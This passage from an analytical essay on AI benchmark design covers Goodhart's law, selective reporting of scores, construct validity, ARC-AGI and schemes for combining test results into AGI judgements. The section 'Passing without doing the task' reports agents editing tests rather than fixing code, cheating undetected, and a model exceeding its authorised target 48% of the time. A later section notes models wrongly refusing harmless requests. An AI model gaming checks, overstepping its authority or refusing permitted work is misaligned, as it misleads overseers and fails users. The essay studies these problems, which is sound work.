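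An evaluator could separate practice from general skill by changing how the tasks are presented while keeping their rules. If a model's score fell sharply when the digits were shuffled or the grids were replaced with strings of letters, familiarity with the format must have contributed to the original score. The drop in scores between versions of ARC-AGI is weaker evidence. In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that all the main approaches scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. But ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder, and within a year competition entries on limited hardware had nearly closed the gap.

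### Goodhart's law

Popular benchmarks are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. ARC-AGI became such a target. In 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on it, and by the end of 2025, four leading AI companies were reporting their scores on it.

A calculation shows why this makes a score less informative. Suppose models' scores differ for two unrelated reasons: general ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and preparation for this test, with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a bell curve, ability accounts on average for $10^2/(10^2+5^2)$, or 80%, of a model's lead over the mean. Now suppose the test becomes famous, and some companies prepare intensively while others don't, so the standard deviation for preparation rises to 10. Ability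 then accounts for only half of a lead. A model that scores 20 points above the mean is probably about 10 points above it in ability, compared with 16 before the test became famous.

The score still has some value, and preparation sometimes produces methods that are useful elsewhere, though it is often hard to tell whether it has. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the start-up Poetiq built a system around Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that Poetiq's solver has a model write code for each puzzle, then runs the code, checks it and fixes errors. When an observer objected that the approach might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that only the solver was specialised and that the system behind it was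 for general use.

Writing and checking code is a useful general method, but it depends on having something to check the code against. An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, so a system can immediately discard a program that gets them wrong, but a business plan comes with no such examples.

### Publishing the best result

A company can mislead people without training a model for the test, by testing it many times and choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. It found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and reveal only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

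If all 27 versions are equally good and chance gives each rating an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that submits only one equally good model does not get this advantage. Keeping the test questions secret, the usual safeguard, does not prevent the problem, because a developer can pick the highest rating without knowing the questions.

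Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. If two models are equally good and each of 20 benchmarks favours one or the other by chance, both companies will usually have around ten wins to advertise. Astra's launch shows how much emphasis can matter even when a company also publishes its weaker results. As noze points out, the tables containing the three near-perfect scores also show Astra in last place on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. ARC Prize's tests showed that the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on the harness.

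Naming the benchmark, version and settings before the test would prevent most of this and make a poor result harder to leave out.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests can either fix the program or edit the tests. A scoring rule based only on whether the tests pass gives both the same credit.

Undetected cheating can reverse a ranking. Suppose an honest system solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and reports failure on the rest. Another system solves 50% and cheats undetected on half of the remainder. It scores 75% and appears much better than the first.

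How often models overstep their instructions can change quickly between releases. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, so the result would be more convincing if an outside evaluator reproduced it.

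A system can also get a right answer within the rules while skipping the work the question was meant to require. When Tier 4 came out, AI models had solved three of its problems between them, relying on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Tier 4 problems require only a final answer, so a model that computes a few cases, spots a pattern and guesses correctly gets full marks. FrontierMath Erdős prevents this by requiring a proof.

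### No test of everything

Even if a benchmark's questions are secret, its answer key is correct and no one cheats, it can still be a poor measure of general intelligence, because people may draw broader conclusions from the score than the tasks support. Only about half of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that a finite dataset, however large, can't stand for vision or language understanding in general, because its designers had to choose particular objects, labels and sources. The title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold oddly assorted objects, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues compared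 influential benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to this museum.

Adding more tasks to a benchmark wouldn't solve the problem that it can't cover everything a system should know. Chollet's ARC-AGI might, because it tests a system's ability to learn, which the system could then use on tasks the benchmark leaves out. But this assumes that a system that quickly learns the rules of coloured-grid puzzles will learn other things quickly too. That is plausible for people, but for machines it needs evidence from other kinds of tasks.

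ARC Prize doesn't treat any single version of its benchmark as the final test. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is a reason to look for more such tasks, and only repeated failure to find them would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

### The case for one sharp test

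A narrow benchmark can reveal a change that a broad average would hide. For about five years, making language models larger did little to raise their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Then OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far higher. The ARC Prize Foundation says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of such systems.

A single benchmark can show a gain that an average would hide. If a new kind of model gains 50 points on one benchmark and nothing on 19 others, an equally weighted average rises by only 2.5 points, which could easily pass for ordinary progress. A single test is also easier to investigate. Researchers can look at the puzzles a model has newly solved and form a theory of what changed, whereas a rise in a composite index may have dozens of causes.

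The people who run ARC-AGI-1 also claim that it was the only such signal, which is harder to accept. Epoch AI's index shows a clear lead for o1 over a later model without reasoning, although Epoch AI built the index afterwards. Reasoning models were also not the only systems to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. In the same year, competition entrants raised the best score by more than 20 points, largely through test-time training. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would have known that something important had happened, but would have had to study the systems to find out what.

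A sharp benchmark tests a specific hypothesis about what current AI systems can't do. It is useful for detecting when they gain that ability, but it loses most of its value once they can do it.

ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to measure what the Foundation calls the "invention gap", according to Faisal. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. This focus makes sense because ARC Prize's organisers think leading systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

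Designing such a test will be difficult. If the designers already know the idea that solves a task, that idea, or something close to it, may have been in a model's training data. If nobody knows it, the designers need another way to recognise a good answer. A proof checker can do that for mathematics, but no equivalent exists for a new kind of game or a better scientific question. The series has also relied on tasks that ordinary people find easy, which would be hard to continue in a test of invention because ordinary people don't often invent things on demand.

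### When ten benchmarks fail together

Adding benchmarks is the obvious remedy for the weaknesses of one, but it works only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each of $n$ tests measures ability with an error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the error in their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

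For $\sigma = 10$ points, this gives:

| Number of tests | Unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$) | Partly shared errors ($\rho = 0.5$) | Identical errors ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 10 |

Using ten tests instead of one removes about two thirds of the uncertainty if their errors are unrelated. But if half of the error variance is shared, increasing the number of tests from ten to 100 barely reduces the uncertainty.

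The extreme case of shared error is a single leak that exposes every benchmark. Suppose the questions and answers of ten public benchmarks are all on one website, and a company trains its model on a copy of that site. If each score rises by 15 points as a result, so does the average. Because the ten results agree, an evaluator is likely to mistake the error for confirmation. If the site has a 20% chance of leaking into the training data, there is a 20% chance that all ten benchmarks leak, compared with about one in ten million if each had an independent 20% chance.

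ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 show how two tests can share a weakness without sharing any secret questions. They use the same grids, digits and colours, and ARC-AGI-2's 400 public training puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1. A model trained on millions of generated puzzles in this format would probably do better on both tests, so a high score on the second would add less evidence of general intelligence than a high score on a test in another format.

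A useful companion to a benchmark removes one suspected cause of error while testing the same ability as far as possible. The rebuilt version of ExploitBench does this by leaving out old vulnerabilities. FrontierMath Erdős removes two causes, because there were no published solutions to leak and a lucky guess gets no credit. It is much harder than Tier 4, though, so the gap between 97.6% and 3% can't be attributed to leaks or guesses alone. Both benchmarks depend on a computer to check the result. If a model is good at exactly the tasks a computer can check, both will overestimate its ability in the same way, and so will any further tests that are scored automatically.

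## Combining the tiers into one judgement

Results from different tiers can conflict, so an evaluator needs a rule for combining them into one judgement. For example, a hypothetical system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains of a core task suite and 20 in the tenth, for a mean of 83. It wins 65% of games in unfamiliar environments with one harness and 98% with another. A week after an evaluator teaches it a set of new procedures, it retains 15% of them, compared with 70% for people.

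### One system under four rules

| Rule | Example | Result for the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | The mean across domains must be at least 80 | Passes with 83 |
| Minimum on every ability | Every domain must reach 50 | Fails, with 20 in one domain |
| Stages in order | A mean of 80, then 80% in unfamiliar environments, then half of human retention | Passes the first stage, passes the second with only one harness and fails the third |
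| Profile with no total | The evaluator reports every result separately | No verdict |

A weighted total assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, at a rate the evaluator can specify. It suits someone who has to rank many systems and can base the weights on real work, such as a company choosing among ten suppliers. The invented system passes partly because this total covers only the core suite. Suppose the evaluator adds the games and retention tiers, gives retention some weight and splits the rest equally between the core suite and the games. With the better harness, the total stays above 80 only if retention gets less than about 14% of the weight. With the other harness, the core suite and the games average 74, so the system fails whatever weight retention gets.

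*Singularity-Bench* (2026) shows how an overall score can hide a zero on one task. It tested 11 AI agents on six AI engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built solutions on all six and would pass under most rules. The other ten agents averaged a seemingly middling 0.60 on the overall index, but six of them scored zero on the inference task (running a trained model). Any rule that set a minimum above zero for each task would have failed those six.

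An evaluator who sets a minimum for every ability assumes that each one is indispensable and that they know how much of it is enough. This suits decisions where one weakness could do serious harm. A hospital can't accept an assistant that forgets patients' allergies, however good it is at mathematics. But the more minimums there are, the more often the result depends on chance. Suppose a system's true ability is 55 in all ten domains, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the minimum is 50, the system has an 84% chance of reaching it in any one domain, but only about an 18% chance of doing so in all ten. Evaluators can reduce this problem by failing a system only when a score is clearly below the minimum. The invented system would still fail, because its score of 20 on 100 questions has a standard error of only 4 points.

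Testing in stages suits evaluators whose later tests are expensive or risky. If a system has to pass every stage, the order of the stages can't change the verdict, but it affects the cost and how much the evaluator learns. An evaluator who began with the week-long retention test would reject the invented system without finding out that it can win 98% of the games.

Readers of a profile must be able to weigh the results themselves. This format suits developers, who need to know what to fix, and researchers, who may not need a verdict. However, people can quote a profile selectively. The developer could advertise the nine scores of 90 while a critic quoted the 15%, and both would be accurate.

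### What the disagreements suggest

Each conflict in the invented system's results has at least two plausible explanations, and a further test could tell them apart.

| Disagreement | Possible explanations | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| A mean of 83, but 20 in one domain | The system lacks the ability, or it can't handle the format of those tasks | Test the same ability in other formats |
| 65% with one harness, 98% with the other | The better harness preserves the model's memory, or its tools do part of the task | Add the memory and the tools one at a time |
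| Good learning in games, but 15% retention after a week | The system never learned the procedures, or it learned them and lost them | Test it immediately after the lesson as well |

The results may also share a cause. Suppose the weak domain is long-term memory storage and the better harness works by preserving the model's earlier reasoning. Poor memory could then explain the 20, the 65% and the 15%. The evaluator could check this by repeating the week-long test with software that saves the model's notes. If retention rose to about 70%, a buyer could largely solve the problem with better software. If it stayed near 15%, the model might be taking poor notes, or the procedures might be hard to put into words.

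If the weak domain is instead hearing, the system has at least two separate weaknesses. The distinction also affects the total, because an evaluator who includes both a memory domain and a retention test may be counting one weakness twice.

*Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes comparing an agent's full score with a score for its "cognitive core". A small gap would indicate competence rather than help from the harness. The idea is useful, but a large gap is ambiguous because a harness can help a model or hold it back. The proposal is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well anyone could separate the core of a commercial model from its software.

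### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies systems by performance and generality. Its grid has six levels of performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general, and contains examples from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
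| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
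| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. A general system's level is the one it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left open how many tasks count as "most". They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. The choice of threshold can change a system's level. Suppose the invented system's scores are percentiles among skilled adults, every domain has the same number of tasks, and the system does equally well on all the tasks within a domain. If "most" means 90% of tasks, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 95%, the score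 in the weak domain determines the overall level, and the system drops two levels to Emerging.

Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate and didn't propose a benchmark. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers could keep extending, with tasks such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. They distinguished what a system can do from what users achieve with it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users found it hard to write good prompts.

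Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a finer scale of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as binary, and instead propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The objection is reasonable because a system that can do 95% of tasks at a given level could occupy the same cell as one that can do all of them, even though a user may need the missing 5%.

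*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the grid has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks, and that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to Google, which wrote the grid. This is a conflict of interest because Google also builds systems that the grid would classify.

### DeepMind's readings of a profile

The later DeepMind protocol by Burnell and colleagues produces a profile instead of a level, and they interpret three kinds of profile. If the hypothetical system's scores were percentiles in their sample of adults, its score of 20 would give it the lowest interpretation, "significant cognitive weaknesses", which applies to any system with at least one faculty below the median.

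A system at the 10th percentile on everything would get the same reading. The reading therefore depends only on the lowest score, and only the full profile shows how different the two systems are. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to report the uncertainty in each result, which can come from poor tasks, tests that measure the wrong ability or randomness in the system's answers. Given that uncertainty, a score just below the median might not justify calling a faculty weak.

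### Chojecki's AAI scale

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines a composite index with stages. The name refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale has ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of the system's world model, and economic throughput. The index is a weighted geometric mean:

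$$C = \left(\prod_x x^{w_x}\right)^{1/W}$$

Here $x$ is the score, from 0 to 1, on an axis, $w_x$ is that axis's weight, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. A zero on any axis makes the index zero. If the invented system's ten domains were equally weighted axes, its index would be 0.77, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.83.

Chojecki also suggests a penalty for uneven systems, which by default multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median. For the invented system, this factor is $\sqrt{20/90}$, or 0.47, and the index falls to about 0.37. A system that scored 0.40 on every axis would then rank higher. This penalty is hard to justify because the geometric mean already penalises the same weakness.

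A system's level depends on gates, which are minimums that a high index can't replace. These are some of the default thresholds:

| Axis | AAI-2, "self-improving AI" | AAI-3, "baby AGI" | AAI-4, "full AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Some gates require testing over time. To reach AAI-2, a system must keep improving for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It must also retain 80% of its original index for seven days while evaluators change the interfaces it uses and nobody repairs it. For AAI-3, it must find and adopt a new tool, and the resulting gain must disappear when the evaluator removes the tool. Removing the tool is a good check because it rules out improvements that would have happened anyway. But because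 the scale emphasizes self-improvement, a system could match human professionals at every task and still not count as AGI.

Averaging can weaken a gate, as it does on the memory axis. Chojecki averages two scores, one for how slowly the system forgets and one for how reliably it retrieves recorded facts. If the invented system forgets exponentially, 15% retention after a week implies a half-life of about 2.6 days. With a week as the shortest acceptable half-life, its forgetting score is 0.06. Perfect retrieval would raise the average to 0.53, which is enough to pass the AAI-2 memory gate if the evaluator uses the raw score. Chojecki suggests an additional gate that requires delayed recall at the human median, and this system would fail it.

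A follow-up, Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), makes a profile the main result and records the agent's worst score in each family of tests. By this rule, the invented system would get 65% for unfamiliar environments. Using the worst score is suitably cautious for safety decisions, but that score can only stay the same or fall as evaluators add tests. A thoroughly tested system could therefore look worse than an equally good one that had taken fewer tests.

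### Which schemes have results for real systems?

No published programme appears to have run all four tiers on a real system under one protocol. Morris and colleagues placed real systems on their grid, but without a standard set of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues assessed real models, but mainly within the core-suite tier. Burnell and colleagues' profiles are hypothetical, and Chojecki tested no real agents. An illustrative table for the AAI scale gives an index of 0.40 to an invented agent that scores zero for self-revision, although the formula would give an index of zero.

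*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates six real systems on seven dimensions, once for when they are working with a user and once for when they are idle. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, averaged 2.29 while active and 0.57 while idle. Combining the two averages into one score would hide how little the agent does without a user.

The assessors scored five of the six systems from documentation. The sixth, Airi, had the highest averages, 3.71 and 3.86, and its own developer assessed it. Airi may deserve those scores, but readers can't tell how much of its lead comes from the different method and assessor.

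### Do the tests agree for the right reasons?

Before combining tests, an evaluator should check that they measure what their labels suggest. Tests of the same ability should rank systems similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. Tests of different abilities should be separable, which is called discriminant validity. Suppose an evaluator gives 50 systems a memory quiz, a planning quiz and a long task that depends on memory. These are two possible sets of correlations:

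| Pair of tests | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Memory quiz and memory task | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Memory quiz and planning quiz | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the "bad sign" column, the quizzes agree with each other more than the memory tests do. They may mostly measure skill at quizzes.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After dropping eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format, they found that benchmarks for the same capability usually agreed. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks, so the results gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

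If every tier uses the same kind of automatic grader, agreement among the tiers may partly reflect the grader. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format affected agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. When Desai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which a language model scored one benchmark but not the other, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater agreement.

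A benchmark's label can also be wrong about what it measures. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't show which.

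Refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones can be measured separately. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, and test answers were easier to predict using two separate abilities than one. A model that refused everything would score well on a total that included only refusals.

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge doesn't prove that they are the same ability, because model size could raise both. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main component that all the benchmarks share and then checking whether tests of the same ability still agree. Their study excluded multi-turn tasks and tasks that require human scoring, so it provides little evidence on whether long or interactive tests agree with core suites.

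Agreement is weak evidence when it comes from only a few systems. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can research the inner workings of models, reports a rank correlation of 0.8 with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The paper calls this correlation strong, but it is based on only four models. Of the 24 ways to rank four models, four give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random ranking would reach that level one time in six.

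This also limits what the invented system can show. If it scores low on both the memory domain and retention after a week, the results support a diagnosis of poor memory, but validating the two tests would require results from many systems with different levels of ability.

### What it costs

Checking the tests against each other is relatively cheap for short questions. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 graphics processors for all their models and benchmarks. Long runs cost far more. Testing 53 models once would cost about $1 million at the price of GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run, $18,817. Testing each model with a second harness could more than double the total, because Astra's runs with the standard harness cost more.

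Human testing adds expense and delay. At the $115 to $140 that the ARC Prize Foundation paid per session, testing 100 people twice, a week apart, would cost $23,000 to $28,000 before recruitment. Some participants wouldn't return for the second session, and those who did might have better memories or more patience than the rest. A larger budget can pay for more participants but can't shorten the week between sessions. The 30-day memory requirement for AAI-3 is even harder to test, because a developer may replace the model before the test ends.

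If a test stays secret, outsiders can't judge whether it is fair. Chojecki proposes generating tasks from random seeds that the evaluator keeps secret during testing and publishes afterwards. Outsiders could then recreate the tasks and check the results. The evaluator would have to generate new tasks for the next system and show that they were as difficult as the old ones.

An evaluator can save money by running only tests that could change the decision. If a system must score at least 50 in every domain, running more games would waste money on the invented system, because even a perfect result wouldn't make it pass. Retesting its weak domain in another format would cost much less and might reverse the verdict.
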